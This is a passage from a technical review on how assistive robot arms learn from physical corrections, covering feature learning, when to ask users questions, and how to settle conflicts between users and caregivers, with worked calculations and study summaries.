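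| Pouring, after five demonstrations | Fewer key presses and a more efficient motion than with no assistance |

Until CASA learns a new task, it protects users from unwanted help but does not make the task any easier. In the survey, people rated every method poorly on the new tasks until CASA had learned them.

Zurek and colleagues warn that a very noisy operator pursuing a known goal could look like someone attempting a new one. A user with severe tremor might therefore lose assistance when they need it. Withdrawing assistance is safer than steering the cup to the wrong place, but the user has to do all the work.

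### Learning new tasks through repeated use

SARI, the method of Jonnavittula and colleagues, records how the user steers the arm and retrains between uses, so it has no separate teaching phase. One part of the software infers the task from the user's commands so far, and another predicts what the user would do next. A third part, the discriminator, estimates whether the current command resembles earlier ones and sets the robot's share of control accordingly. The software creates unfamiliar examples for the discriminator by distorting recorded motions.

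In the first study, 10 people without disabilities repeatedly used a Franka arm to reach a cup and open a drawer, neither of which the robot had seen before. At first they steered the whole way. After six repetitions of the drawer task, they spent significantly less of the time steering than they did without assistance.

Another 10 people without disabilities compared SARI with CASA on a different arm. They used the arm to drop a lemon into a pan, pour in soup and stir. The robot's share of control could not exceed 60%. When pouring or stirring was new to the robot, CASA misidentified the motion as one it had learned, so it stayed close to that cap and the task took longer. SARI's share was significantly lower, and nine of the 10 participants preferred SARI overall. Training a SARI model took less than 10 minutes, compared with more than eight hours for CASA.

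CASA's poor result seems to conflict with Zurek and colleagues' findings, but the tasks were different. All three kitchen tasks involved moving something to the same pan, so much of each new motion may have resembled a familiar one. SARI's developers also ran this comparison, so I would want an independent test before choosing between the methods.

SARI can also perform poorly when a new goal is close to an old one. In a simple model with one direction of movement, a robot that mistakes the new task for a familiar one pulls the arm off target by the distance between the goals multiplied by the robot's maximum share of control. If that share is 60% and the goals are 10 cm apart, the arm settles 6 cm from where the user wants it. Noisier past demonstrations also increase the expected error in this analysis, which is a concern for users with tremor.

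The only disabled participant was a regular user of robot arms, who tested SARI remotely for an hour on two tasks the robot had already learned. The pilot therefore did not show whether SARI returns control properly when a disabled user attempts a new task.

Neither method fits the cup example well, because the arm has the right destination and lacks only a preference about the route. SARI would also imitate the accidental dip if the user repeated it at every drink. A feature for distance from the body would be more useful, because the arm could also apply it when carrying a spoon or a book.

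### Teaching the missing feature with traces

Feature Expansive Reward Learning (FERL), which Bobu and colleagues introduced in 2020, lets a person teach the robot a feature directly. The person moves the arm from a place where the feature is strong to one where it is weak, a movement called a feature trace. To teach closeness to the body, the person could start the trace with the cup near the user's chest and end it where the user feels comfortable.

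The software trains a small neural network, φ, to give each position a value from 0 to 1. Along a trace, every earlier position s should have a higher value than every later position s′. Because people's movements are imperfect, the network treats this as a probability:

P(s ranks above s′) = e^φ(s) / (e^φ(s) + e^φ(s′))

It also learns that all the traces start at about the same high value and end at about the same low one. A few traces provide many comparisons. The traces in the main experiments averaged 39 positions, and a trace of that length gives 741 pairs. Ten such traces give 7,410 pairs, plus 90 that compare starts with starts and ends with ends.

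The robot then adds the feature with a weight of 0 and updates the weights using the correction it could not explain before.

Bobu and colleagues first tested FERL with expert traces on a real JACO arm. One of the six features was distance from a person, with more room kept in front of them than at their side, which is close to what the cup arm needs. More traces generally gave more accurate features. When the network received positions and orientations together, it picked up accidental correlations between them, so the researchers trained it on one or the other.

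Twelve people with technical backgrounds then taught the robot three features in a simulator, using a cursor to give 10 traces for each feature. Their features were far more accurate than untrained ones (p < 0.0001) and not significantly different from the experts' (p = 0.0964). A robot that used these features also learned the overall preferences more accurately than one that learned everything from expert demonstrations.

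However, the researchers told participants which feature to teach. A user who dislikes the path of a cup would first have to work out why, and a feature like "comfort" could be hard to express as a trace.

In the 2022 extension, Bobu and colleagues also let a person teach features one at a time before the robot learns how to combine them. A technician could use this approach to add common features, such as distance from the body, when installing the arm.

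### Moving objects and naming features

Like pushes, traces are ambiguous when two features change together. If a laptop always sits beside a cup, moving the arm away from one also moves it away from the other. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, propose moving the objects instead. The robot replays the same motion in extended reality, which can show virtual objects, while the person rearranges the scene until the motion is acceptable. Because the arm's path stays the same, only the moved object can explain why the motion became acceptable.

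Ngui and colleagues tested their models with a laptop and a cup side by side. When the traces moved the arm, none of the models learned that only the laptop mattered. When the traces moved the laptop instead, one model learned a feature close to the correct one, two others marked too large an area as off limits, and FERL could not connect the feature with the laptop. The researchers made the traces themselves and have not yet run a user study.

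This technique could resolve the earlier confusion between avoiding a laptop and avoiding the user's chest. The user could move a virtual laptop out of the way and find that the path was still unacceptable, then move a virtual figure of themselves and find that the path was now acceptable.

A robot can also direct a person's attention by naming the feature it is unsure about. In Merker and colleagues' method, for example, the robot says it is uncertain how to handle distance to the laptop and asks for more demonstrations. They tested this with 12 people who guided a real Franka arm by hand. In other conditions, the robot gave no guidance or first performed the motion it had learned.

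When the robot named the feature, the learned reward improved by 0.021 on a normalised scale. The reward became worse by 0.018 with no guidance and by 0.016 after the robot showed its motion. Much of the benefit came from giving the new demonstrations more weight for the named feature. Without that weighting, the reward became worse by 0.017 even when the robot named the feature. Naming the feature did not significantly reduce workload, and people liked it as often as seeing the robot's motion, with five votes each.

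This method would not find the problem in the cup example, because a robot can name only features it already has. It could help later, if the arm has a feature for distance from the body but the weight of that feature is still uncertain. Merker and colleagues also suggest that the robot could first ask a yes-or-no question about whether a named feature matters.

### Which methods a user with limited arm movement could use

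| Teaching method | Who has tested it | Use with limited arm movement |
|---|---|---|
| Steering through a new task | People without reported disabilities, by keyboard or joystick | Possible, but several full demonstrations could be exhausting |
| Guiding the arm by hand, for traces or demonstrations | An expert for traces, and 12 people for demonstrations | Usually needs a caregiver |
| Giving traces with a cursor | 12 people with technical backgrounds | Plausible for someone who can control a cursor |
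| Moving virtual objects | The developers | Plausible with a suitable interface, but untested |

Cursor traces look the most promising. In the SARI pilot, the disabled participant controlled a cursor with their wheelchair joystick, so at least some users already have the equipment. Tracing in a simulator also avoids bringing a real cup close to the user's chest at the start of every trace. If someone traces with the real arm, the cup should be empty and the protected constraints should stay on.

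Several changes could reduce the work. Bobu and colleagues let a person rate the start and end of a trace from 0 to 10, so a user who cannot complete the full movement could give a shorter one. They also suggest that the robot could choose informative starting positions. A caregiver could move the arm while the user says when to stop, so that the user still chooses a comfortable distance.

Teaching can save effort even if it is hard. If one trace takes five times as much effort as a push, ten traces take as much effort as 50 pushes. If teaching saves the user one push per drink, at three drinks a day it would save that much effort in about 17 days.

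### Adding distance from the body

Suppose the user gives ten traces with a cursor over two days. Each starts with the simulated cup at their chest and ends 50 cm away. The network learns a closeness value that falls evenly from 1 to 0 over that distance. The software converts this value back into a distance in decimetres to match the scale of the cup's height. The converted feature stops increasing at 50 cm, so moving the cup further away has no added benefit.

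The robot adds the new feature with a weight of 0, so its path does not change. It then replays the original push, (8, 2), on the path it was following at the time. If the bent path stays within 50 cm of the body, both totals change by the same amounts as in the earlier calculation with two features.

FERL uses the one-feature rule, so it would move the distance weight to −1.2. The gate used here tests each feature separately and moves the weight to −0.96. The new feature has no labelled pushes yet, so the robot uses the height curves for it. The height weight does not change, because the push is still below the threshold for that feature.

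| Stage | Height weight | Distance weight |
|---|---|---|
| After the robot holds the push | 0.2 | No such feature |
| After the traces | 0.2 | 0 |
| After the replay | 0.2 | −0.96 |

The robot plans a path with the new weights, checks it against the protected constraints and shows it to the user before the next drink. The cup now passes further from the user's chest, and the accidental dip has not changed the weight on height. If the cup is still too close, the user can push it sideways again, and this time the robot can learn from the push.

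## Holding an ambiguous correction until someone confirms it

With features for both height and distance from the body, the arm can explain most pushes that change the cup's path, but more than one explanation may fit the same push. Suppose the user pushes the cup away from their chest with 6 newtons and down with 5. They may want more room, a lower cup or both, and they may want it for this drink or for every drink. The robot should hold a correction like this, storing it without learning from it until someone confirms or rejects it.

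### What can be unclear about a correction

| What is unclear | Example | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Which feature the person meant | One push moves the cup both outwards and down | The timing of the push, later pushes or a question |
| How long the change should last | The user wants a lower cup while leaning back | Repetition on other days, or a question |
| Whether a spoken claim is true | "My cup is on the side table" | Looking at the side table |

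The confidence test can help detect a push that mixes two features. When the robot tests height alone, the push (6, 5) wastes 36 units of effort and β is 0.028. When it tests distance alone, the push wastes 25 units and β is 0.04. Both values are below the threshold of 0.1, so the robot would learn nothing, but a joint test of the two features finds no wasted effort. If every separate test fails and the joint test passes, the push may combine several preferences, and the robot should hold it. If the joint test fails too, the robot probably lacks a feature. The joint test is informative only when the arm has fewer features than directions of movement. The cup example has two of each, so the joint test always passes there.

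A push gives no evidence about how long the change should last, because the user would push the same way whether they wanted it for today or permanently. Losey and colleagues acknowledge that a person's preferences can change from task to task and even from day to day. The robot can therefore follow the changed path for the current drink and wait for someone to confirm the change before making it permanent.

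### Guessing one feature at a time

The simplest way to avoid a question is to guess. Losey and colleagues' one-feature rule, which they first published in 2018, assumes that a person is trying to change only one feature at any moment. If the person means to change feature i, the probability of the observed change in the feature totals is

P(ΔΦ | i) ∝ exp(|Jᵢ · ΔΦ|)

where Jᵢ is the direction in which the totals would move if only the weight on feature i changed. Calculating Jᵢ takes too long during a motion, so they assume that each weight mainly affects its own feature. The most likely feature is then the one whose total changed most. The person can still correct a different feature a moment later.

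The push (6, 5) raises the summed distance by 9 and lowers the summed height by 7.5. The one-feature rule therefore moves the distance weight from −0.96 to −1.86 and leaves the height weight at 0.2. If the push had slipped by one newton in each component, to (5, 6), the rule would have changed the height weight instead.

The formula also gives a probability that the guess is right, although the rule doesn't use it. With totals of 9 and 7.5, the probability that the user meant distance is e⁹/(e⁹ + e⁷·⁵), or 0.82. This figure depends on the units, so a designer would have to set the scale using pushes whose meaning is known. In metres, the totals are 0.9 and 0.75 and the probability falls to 0.54.

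In Losey and colleagues' user study, guessing helped most when both the height and the angle of the cup were wrong, bringing the final weights significantly closer to the correct ones than the ordinary update did. When only the height was wrong, the overall accuracy of the weights did not differ significantly. Guessing did not reduce the time or force people put into corrections. Participants knew which rule the robot was using, so they may have adapted their pushes to it.

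Later corrections can show whether a guess was wrong. If the user pushes the cup straight back up after a diagonal push, they probably didn't mean to lower it. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* describes a method that learns from a series of corrections together instead of interpreting each one separately. For someone who tires quickly, though, a second push may be harder than answering a question.

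### What the timing of a correction adds

The timing of a correction is also evidence of what the user objects to. If the cup has travelled at the same height for several seconds and the user pushes it only as it nears their chest, they are more likely to be objecting to how close it is than to its height.

*Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) tests whether the timing of a correction helps a robot infer a person's goal. The data came from 120 people at a university who supervised a Kinova arm as it put shaped blocks into matching holes. The arm sometimes aimed slightly off target or at the wrong hole, and people could grab it at any time. The researchers trained one model to predict when a person would step in, given a goal and the arm's motion so far. With Bayes' rule, the same model can estimate which goal best explains when the person stepped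 in. A second model used where the person grabbed the gripper and which way they first moved it.

Together, the two models estimated the goal better than either did alone, as long as the researchers left out corrections made in the last tenth of the motion. With those corrections included, the combination did worse than position and direction alone. Timing also added nothing once the person had finished the correction, because people usually let go very close to the right hole.

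*Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* uses 876 corrections, apparently from the same experiment, and turns each one into a set of comparisons. It ranks the corrected path above the path it replaced, and each moment before the correction above the next, because the robot's behaviour was getting worse in the person's view. Comparing paths worked best for inferring the goal, while comparing moments worked best for predicting when someone would step in, with an average error of about 0.9 seconds. A model that used both kinds of comparison did well at both tasks, including with people whose data it was not trained on. The paper did not use the results to change a robot's behaviour.

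Both sets of results come from people who could grab the arm as soon as they disliked what it was doing. A user who needs four seconds to reach the right joystick mode will correct a problem that began four seconds earlier, when the cup was somewhere else. The robot would have to measure each user's usual delay and subtract it from the time of the correction. Even then, timing can only make it more or less likely that the user meant height rather than distance, and it cannot show whether the user will want the same change tomorrow.

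### When a question is worth its cost

Let π be the probability that the person wants the proposed change. If the robot learns, it risks a wrong acceptance, with cost C_A. If it refuses, it risks a wrong refusal, with cost C_R. If it asks and gets a reliable answer, it avoids both errors but pays the cost of the question, C_Q. The expected costs are

learn: (1 − π)C_A

refuse: πC_R

ask: C_Q

Suppose a wrong acceptance carries a penalty of 10, because the user has to put up with a bad path and then undo it. A wrong refusal carries a penalty of 2, because the user has to push again, and a question carries a penalty of 1.

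| π | Learn | Refuse | Ask | Cheapest choice | Cheapest if a question costs 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 7 | 0.6 | 1 | Refuse | Refuse |
| 0.6 | 4 | 1.2 | 1 | Ask | Refuse |
| 0.82 | 1.8 | 1.64 | 1 | Ask | Refuse |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 1 | Learn | Learn |

Refusing has a lower expected loss than asking when 2π is less than 1, so the robot refuses when π is below 0.5. Learning has a lower expected loss than asking when 10(1 − π) is less than 1, so the robot learns when π is above 0.9. Between these values it asks. It therefore asks about the diagonal push, where π = 0.82 for the change in distance.

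If the user answers through a slow interface and a question costs 2, it never pays to ask. The robot refuses below 0.83, where learning and refusing cost the same, and learns above it. In general, there are values of π at which asking pays only if

C_Q < C_A × C_R / (C_A + C_R)

which is about 1.67 with these costs.

This result assumes that a wrong refusal is a single event. A user who wants the cup lower at every drink has to repeat the push each time if the robot refuses, but has to answer a question only once. If the user would push five times before the robot reconsidered, the penalty for a wrong refusal is 10 instead of 2. Asking is then worthwhile at probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8, even when the penalty for a question is 2. Designers should therefore add up the penalty for a refusal over all the drinks it is likely to affect.

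The harm from a mistake also depends on the change. Tightening a personal safety limit by mistake does little harm, so the robot can usually tighten one without asking.

### Checking a claim before asking about it

Only the user knows how high they like the cup, but the robot can check for itself whether the cup is on the side table. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Yield*, developed a method called GAVA for spoken corrections that may be factually wrong. It chooses among accepting a claim, rejecting it, inspecting the world and asking the speaker:

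1. If the robot's observations already confirm the claim, it accepts. If they contradict it, it rejects. Otherwise it treats the claim as unknown.
2. For an unknown claim, it calculates the expected costs of accepting, rejecting and asking.
3. It looks for an inspection that could settle the matter, such as opening a cupboard.
4. If inspecting costs less than the cheapest alternative, it inspects and returns to step 1. If not, it takes the cheapest alternative.

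The costs of accepting and rejecting are the same as those of learning and refusing above. GAVA's cost of asking allows for unreliable answers:

ask: C_Q + (1 − γ)R + γ(1 − η)[πC_R + (1 − π)C_A]

Here R is the cost of accepting or rejecting without an answer, whichever is lower. The probability that the reply settles the question is γ, and the probability that such a reply is correct is η. The cost of inspecting is

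inspect: C_I + (1 − ρ)r

where C_I is the cost of the inspection, ρ is the probability that it settles the matter, and r is the cost of the cheapest alternative.

In one of Cheng and colleagues' examples, a speaker says that a saltshaker is in a certain cabinet. With π at 0.5 and each error costing 1, accepting and rejecting the claim both have an expected cost of 0.5. Asking a question costs 0.25 and inspecting costs 0.10, so the robot opens the cabinet. It finds a glass bottle and a plate and rejects the claim. It concludes only that the saltshaker is not in that cabinet, because seeing everything in one cabinet doesn't show what is in the others.

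In the cup example, the formula for asking gives very different results for different speakers. Cheng and colleagues' tests included a highly reliable speaker (γ = 0.95, η = 0.98) and a moderately reliable one (γ = 0.70, η = 0.90). With the costs of 10, 2 and 1, the robot should ask the highly reliable speaker when π is between about 0.58 and 0.89, but it should never ask the moderately reliable one. A user whose speech software often fails could therefore lose the chance to answer questions, unless the designer finds a more reliable way for them to respond.

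Cheng and colleagues tested GAVA in ALFWorld, a text-only simulation of household tasks. At 162 points in these tasks, they created a true claim about an object's location and a matching false one that named another place the robot could reach. They worded each claim in neutral, doubtful and authoritative styles, for a total of 972 corrections. A robot that always accepted, always rejected, or accepted any claim it could act on was right half the time. GAVA and a robot that always inspected were right every time. Cheng and colleagues don't treat this as an advantage for GAVA, because inspections in the simulation always gave complete and correct information.

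They also assigned a penalty of 1 to each action, 1.75 to each question and 6 to each error. When the speaker was always right, GAVA had a lower penalty than always inspecting, but no lower than a simple rule that inspected whenever inspecting carried a smaller penalty than asking.

GAVA reduced the cost more when it started with a better estimate of π, based on where objects usually were in the training games. The table shows how this version compared with others on 77 of the 162 points. Negative numbers mean that GAVA had a lower cost.

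| Compared with | Difference in average cost | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GAVA with π always starting at 0.5 | −0.517 | −0.714 to −0.252 |
| Always inspecting | −0.577 | −0.765 to −0.321 |
| The same estimates, but only accepting or rejecting | −0.639 | −1.275 to −0.166 |
| The same estimates, with questions but no inspections | −0.208 | −0.630 to 0.224 |

The last comparison doesn't show whether inspecting adds anything to well-judged questions, because the two methods tied at 63 of the 77 points and the interval for the difference includes zero. The better estimates also came with four mistakes in 308 trials.

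The study involved no people, cameras or physical robots. Every method completed every task, so the experiment couldn't show whether checking claims prevents failures. On a real arm, a camera might miss a cup behind a box, and an inspection would make the user wait longer for a drink.

GAVA's order of steps, inspecting before asking, still suits an assistive arm. If the user says their cup is on the side table, the arm can look there before it asks. If a caregiver says the tea has cooled, the arm should measure the temperature, because tea that is still hot could scald the user. The robot cannot tell by inspection what the diagonal push meant, so it has to ask. When a correction contains several claims, GAVA accepts those it can confirm and leaves the unknown ones pending, much as a hold does.

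### How often other systems ask

Three other systems from 2026 also decide when a robot should ask. They deal with requests and tasks rather than physical corrections.

*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) distinguishes an unclear instruction from a task the robot cannot do. The software generates ten possible motions and predicts the result of each, and a vision-language model judges which results match the instruction. The software then uses conformal prediction to decide which options to keep, so that the robot keeps every correct option in at least 85% of cases. If one motion remains, the robot carries it out. If several options remain, it asks. If the only option left is "none of the above", it requests a physical demonstration.

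On a real Franka arm, asking raised success on ambiguous instructions by 15 percentage points, and training on the demonstrations added another 15. In a task where the arm put a cup in one of two bins, people intervened for 6% of the steps on average, compared with 10% when they decided for themselves when to step in and 16% when the robot requested help because its motion models disagreed. But Yuan and colleagues count a question as a single step of intervention, because they consider answering easier than steering. For someone who answers by sip-and-puff, this count could greatly understate the effort.

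He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PACT*, studied a robot that helps the same household over several days and has a limited number of questions to ask each day. They score it by dividing its accuracy by one plus the average number of questions per step:

utility = accuracy / (1 + questions per step)

For example, a robot that is right 60% of the time and never asks scores 0.6. A robot that asks a question at every second step has to be right 90% of the time to get the same score.

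In tests with ten simulated people, the versions that asked questions generally identified the person's needs better than those that didn't. The version that asked most was not the most efficient. The two most successful versions learned when to ask, and often asked many questions at first and fewer as they built up a history. One of them used a threshold equal to the penalty for asking a question divided by the penalty for an error. With penalties of 1 and 10, the threshold is 0.1, which matches the rule above to stop asking when the risk of a wrong acceptance falls below 10%. The simulated people always answered correctly, and every question carried the same penalty.

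*PARAssist* (Aliasghari and Nejat, 2026) focuses on what to ask the user. When a user says "help me with the laundry", the software generates ten possible tasks and ranks them by how well they fit the situation and the kinds of help this person usually requests. It then offers the highest-ranked tasks as yes-or-no questions and can add a reason, such as having seen the user in the laundry room two minutes earlier.

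At least one of the top two suggestions was suitable in 29 of 30 trials using recorded videos. Preparing the suggestions took 56 to 76 seconds on average. A faster setting took 20 to 24 seconds and produced a suitable suggestion in 25 trials. Aliasghari and Nejat have not yet run a user study.

| System | When it asks | Main gain | Who answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | When several options remain | 15 points more success on ambiguous instructions | People working with a real arm |
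| He and colleagues | When a learned rule predicts that it needs to, within a daily budget | Better understanding of the person's needs | Simulated people |
| Aliasghari and Nejat | When a request is ambiguous | A suitable option among the top two in 29 of 30 trials | Nobody in the video trials |

These figures measure different things, so they don't show which system asks least. None of them shows how often users of assistive arms would accept being asked. The daily budget, the yes-or-no format and the "none of the above" option are the parts most worth copying. A one-minute delay would be unacceptable in the middle of a drink, but it doesn't matter if the robot prepares its question between drinks.

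### What a hold stores

No published study appears to have tested a hold on an assistive arm, so the rest of this design follows from the cost rule and from what users find tiring. For the diagonal push, the robot could store this record:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| The push and the path at the time | (6, 5) newtons at the middle waypoint |
| Possible meanings | Distance 0.82, height 0.18 |
| Possible changes | Distance weight from −0.96 to −1.86, or height weight from 0.2 to 0.95 |
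| Situation | Lunch, full cup, user leaning back |
| Source | The user, by hand |
| Progress | Not yet asked, no repeats |

The robot needs to keep the original push as well as the proposed weights. If it learns something else before the user answers, the old proposals may no longer be right, and it will have to replay the push on the path it was following when the user pushed. It also needs to keep a record of the situation, because three similar pushes made only when the user was leaning back would suggest a preference tied to posture.

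While a correction is on hold, the weights do not change, and the arm yields to it for that drink only, as it does for an unexplained push. It should tell the user that it has stored the correction but not learned from it.

### Wording the question

The question should describe what the user will see, not what will happen to the weights. For the diagonal push, the robot could ask, "At lunch you moved the cup out and down. What should I do from now on?" The choices would be "further away", "lower", "both" and "neither". "Both" is necessary because the 0.82 and 0.18 come from a model in which the user meant only one thing. If the user chooses "neither", the robot discards the proposed changes and treats the push as an accident or a correction it cannot explain. The robot also needs to offer "only that time", so that the user can say what they meant without accepting a permanent change.

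The screen can show each path as a short animation, because a user may not know how far "further away" is. If the choices scroll past and the user selects one with a puff, the robot should show the most likely one first to shorten the wait.

Answers can contain mistakes too. Suppose π is 0.7 for a proposed change, and the user's yes-or-no answers come through correctly three times in four. After a "yes", the probability becomes

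(0.7 × 0.75) / (0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25) = 0.875

This is still below the 0.9 needed for learning. A second "yes" raises it to about 0.95, if errors in the two answers are independent. A user whose answers are right 95% of the time needs to answer only once. Cheng and colleagues list as a limitation that GAVA follows any reply that settles the question instead of combining it with the earlier estimate.

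### Silence, expiry and batches of questions

The robot must not treat silence as consent. The user may be asleep, in pain or unable to make the interface respond. If they answer 60% of questions regardless of what they want, a missing answer is no evidence either way, and π does not change. Learning from silence would also impose a deadline for answering, which is hardest to meet for people with the slowest interfaces. After an unanswered question, the robot should leave the weights unchanged and wait for a better time to ask again.

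A hold should expire, because people forget why they pushed and their needs change. The robot should count uses rather than days, so that a week in hospital doesn't use up the time. For example, it could close a hold after 20 drinks, or about a week at three drinks a day, without a repeat or an answer. When a hold expires, the old weights stay in place, but the robot should keep the record in its log and reopen it if a similar push occurs.

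Asking several questions together can save effort. Suppose a question takes a user 2 units of effort: 1.5 to switch the joystick from steering to answering and 0.5 to answer. Under the original penalties for mistakes, a single question is never worthwhile. Three questions asked together take 1.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 3 units, or 1 each, which makes asking worthwhile whenever π is between 0.5 and 0.9. Batching can therefore make it worthwhile to consult users with slow interfaces when single questions would take too much effort.

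The robot should first combine holds about the same feature, so that four similar pushes lead to one question. If it still has more questions than the user wants to answer, it should choose those that would prevent the most expected loss. For each question, this is the expected loss from learning or from refusing, whichever is smaller. That loss is 1.6 at π = 0.8 and 1.2 at π = 0.6, so the first question is more useful. The user should set the daily limit on questions and the time of day when the robot asks them. If a question blocks the current task, such as which of two cups to fetch, the robot should ask it immediately.

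The robot should normally ask the user these questions, although a disagreement with a caregiver can change who needs to answer. In the cup example, the user has chosen to answer questions after dinner. The robot then shows them the lunchtime push with the animated paths, and they select "lower" because their hand had slipped sideways. The robot raises the height weight from 0.2 to 0.95, leaves the distance weight at −0.96 and checks the new path against the protected constraints. The one-feature rule would have changed the distance weight instead.

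## Settling conflicting corrections from users and caregivers

The user's answer can settle what a held correction meant, but a caregiver may want the opposite. Suppose the same arm also feeds the user soup. It stops the spoon 10 cm from the user's mouth and waits for them to lean forward. The user pushes the spoon back to 12 cm because they need a moment to get ready to swallow. At the next meal, the caregiver pushes it forward to 6 cm to avoid spills, because they have to wash the user's shirts. Both pushes are deliberate and waste little effort, so the confidence test accepts both.

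### Telling a conflict from a change of mind

If the robot stores only the size and direction of each push, a disagreement between a user and a caregiver looks the same as one person changing their mind. The robot also needs to record who made each correction, when, and in what setting.

| Corrections in the record | Likely explanation | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The user pushes the spoon back, then forward a minute later | The first push slipped or went too far | Follow the second push and hold both |
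| The user pushes it back when upright and forward when reclining | They want a different distance in each posture | Store the posture with each distance |
| The user pushes it back in May and forward at every meal in June | They have changed their mind | Replace the old distance |
| The user pushes it back and the caregiver pushes it forward | They disagree, or the caregiver is acting for the user | Find out whose wish the second push expressed |

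A single opposite push from the user is weak evidence that they have changed their mind. Suppose one in ten of their pushes goes the wrong way by accident, and the robot starts with a 5% probability that they have changed their mind. A push in the new direction is nine times as likely if they have as if they haven't. If these accidents are independent, the probability rises to 32% after one such push, 81% after two and 97% after three. With the earlier threshold of 0.9 for learning without asking, the robot would replace the old distance after the third push.

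The input device often shows who made a correction. A joystick or straw command almost always comes from the user, but either person could have pushed the arm. The caregiver could identify their pushes by wearing a tag or pressing a button first, and the robot should hold off on learning from any push whose source it can't identify.

A caregiver who pushes the arm may be carrying out the wish of a user who can't push it. The robot could let the caregiver mark a push as requested by the user, then ask the user to confirm the request through their own interface. Without that confirmation, a caregiver could record their own preference as the user's.

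### Warning people about a clash

Some conflicts arise because one person doesn't know what the other has chosen. *Designing for Caregiving* (Stegner and Mutlu, 2022), a field study of a senior living facility, found that residents' everyday preferences, such as the order of their blankets, were not in their medical records, so each caregiver had to learn them over time. A caregiver who moves the spoon may likewise not know that the user moved it the day before.

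A robot can detect some clashes while a person is still teaching it. Koay, Webster and colleagues (2021), in *Use and usability of software verification methods to detect behaviour interference*, built a checker for a home robot that follows if-then rules, each with a set of conditions and a priority. If every condition of rule A is also a condition of rule B, A can run whenever B can. If A has the higher priority, it overrides B, which never runs. If their priorities are equal, A interferes with B, and the robot may run either. The checker compares a new rule with all the existing ones in less than a second.

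For example, the user's rule might be to stop the spoon at 12 cm during meals, and the caregiver's rule might be to stop it at 6 cm during meals when the user is reclining. The user's rule is more general, so both rules apply when the user reclines during a meal. If they have equal priority, the arm could stop the spoon at either distance.

Koay and colleagues asked 20 people aged 26 to 69 to play technicians setting up a Care-O-bot 3, a mobile robot with an arm, for a fictitious older woman. Some of the instructions for the robot conflicted on purpose. For example, it was supposed to go to the kitchen when the kettle was on, but under a later instruction it was supposed to go to the sofa in the same situation. Each participant taught the robot some rules with warnings on and others with warnings off.

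Participants rated the system 4.0 on a five-point scale for helping them resolve inconsistencies when it issued warnings, and 3.3 when it did not. It scored 4.45 with warnings and 3.8 without them for helping participants understand interference. Both differences were significant, and the warnings did not make the system noticeably harder to use. The researchers found no significant effect of programming experience, although only eight participants had programmed a robot before.

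The participants were rating their own understanding, and the study did not report how many clashes they resolved correctly. The clashes were also between rules in one set of instructions, so nobody had to yield to another person. An arm could still time its warning the same way. When the caregiver pushes the spoon forward, the robot can tell them that the user chose 12 cm on Tuesday, and a caregiver who didn't know may put it back.

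### Why averaging fails

If the robot treats all corrections as coming from one person, it learns a compromise that neither person chose. Suppose the user moves the spoon to 12 cm, the caregiver moves it to 6 cm, and each correction moves the stored distance halfway to where that person put the spoon. If they take turns, the stored distance soon alternates between 10 cm after the user's correction and 8 cm after the caregiver's. If the user gags when the spoon is closer than 11 cm, and soup spills when it stops beyond 7 cm, neither distance works for either person, and they have to keep correcting the robot at every meal.

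Averaging all the corrections stops the cycle but gives more influence to whoever corrects more often. With equal numbers of pushes, the average is 9 cm. If the caregiver pushes twice as often as the user, it falls to 8 cm. A user who tires after a few pushes would therefore gradually lose control of how they are fed.

The robot should also average each person's pushes separately when it reduces the effect of tremor. If the user pushes outward with 8 newtons and the caregiver pushes inward with 8 newtons, their combined average is zero, the same as if neither had pushed.

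A compromise can work if the robot asks each person what range of distances they would accept. If the user is comfortable at 8 cm or more and the caregiver can manage with up to 9 cm, a distance between 8 and 9 cm suits both. The robot cannot infer these ranges from the pushes to 12 cm and 6 cm, because a push shows only where a person put the spoon.

### Rules for deciding who prevails

When no distance suits both people, the robot needs another rule. The table shows what the robot would do with the spoon under each possible rule if the caregiver pushed it last.

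| Rule | Where the spoon stops |
|---|---|
| The latest correction wins | 6 cm, until the user pushes again |
| The user decides | 12 cm |
| The caregiver decides | 6 cm |
| The owner decides | Depends on who bought the arm |
| Authority depends on the subject | 12 cm if the distance is a matter of comfort, or a clinician's choice if it affects safe swallowing |
| Each person has a profile | 12 cm when the user starts the meal, 6 cm when the caregiver does |
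| Hold and ask both | No lasting change until they answer |
| Weigh the reasons | Depends on the score of each reason |

None of these rules may take the spoon past a protected constraint, which applies to both people.

### The latest correction

It makes sense for the robot to follow the latest correction during the current motion, because the person who just corrected it can usually see what is happening. In *Considerations for End-User Development in the Caregiving Domain*, Stegner, Porfirio and colleagues (2024) describe a fictional case based on their earlier fieldwork. One caregiver has told a robot to empty a resident's bin, but when it arrives, another caregiver is using the bin to sort the resident's mail. The second caregiver needs to be able to postpone the task.

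If the most recent correction always set the arm's lasting behavior, whoever was there last would decide the user's next meal. A new caregiver could undo the user's choice at every shift change. Stegner and colleagues also consider serving requests in the order they arrive, but reject this because an urgent request would have to wait behind routine ones. For preferences, giving priority to the first request would be even worse, because whoever set up the arm could keep their choice in place indefinitely.

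### The user

Bedaf, Draper and colleagues (2016), in *Can a service robot which supports independent living of older people disobey a command?*, describe 21 focus groups in the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and France in which older people strongly favoured leaving decisions to the user. The 122 participants were 55 older people, 30 relatives or other informal carers, and 37 professionals. They discussed a fictional 78-year-old woman who has a robot fetch her drinks, although her nurse wants her to walk to the kitchen to help her leg ulcers heal.

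Most of the older participants said the user should stay in control, even when others disapprove of the decision. The carers largely agreed but made an exception for people with cognitive impairments, and some professionals made another for safety. However, the researchers recruited only older people without cognitive decline, so the people the carers would exclude from the rule had no chance to respond.

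In a smaller project, reported in *What a healthcare worker wants, what a disabled person needs*, Jayaraman, Cruz-Sandoval and colleagues (2024) designed robots with three people with mild cognitive impairment, two with dementia and eight care professionals. The professionals mostly wanted robots that would help with care and provide company, while the people with impairments wanted more active help with independence and learning. One of them said, "The machine shouldn't think for me", but wanted its help in making decisions.

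In a second project, Jayaraman and colleagues found that nine health workers welcomed technology for assessing cancer patients' pain, but neither of the two patients who took part wanted it. The numbers are tiny and neither project involved a robot arm, but the projects show that well-meaning professionals can misjudge what the people they care for want.

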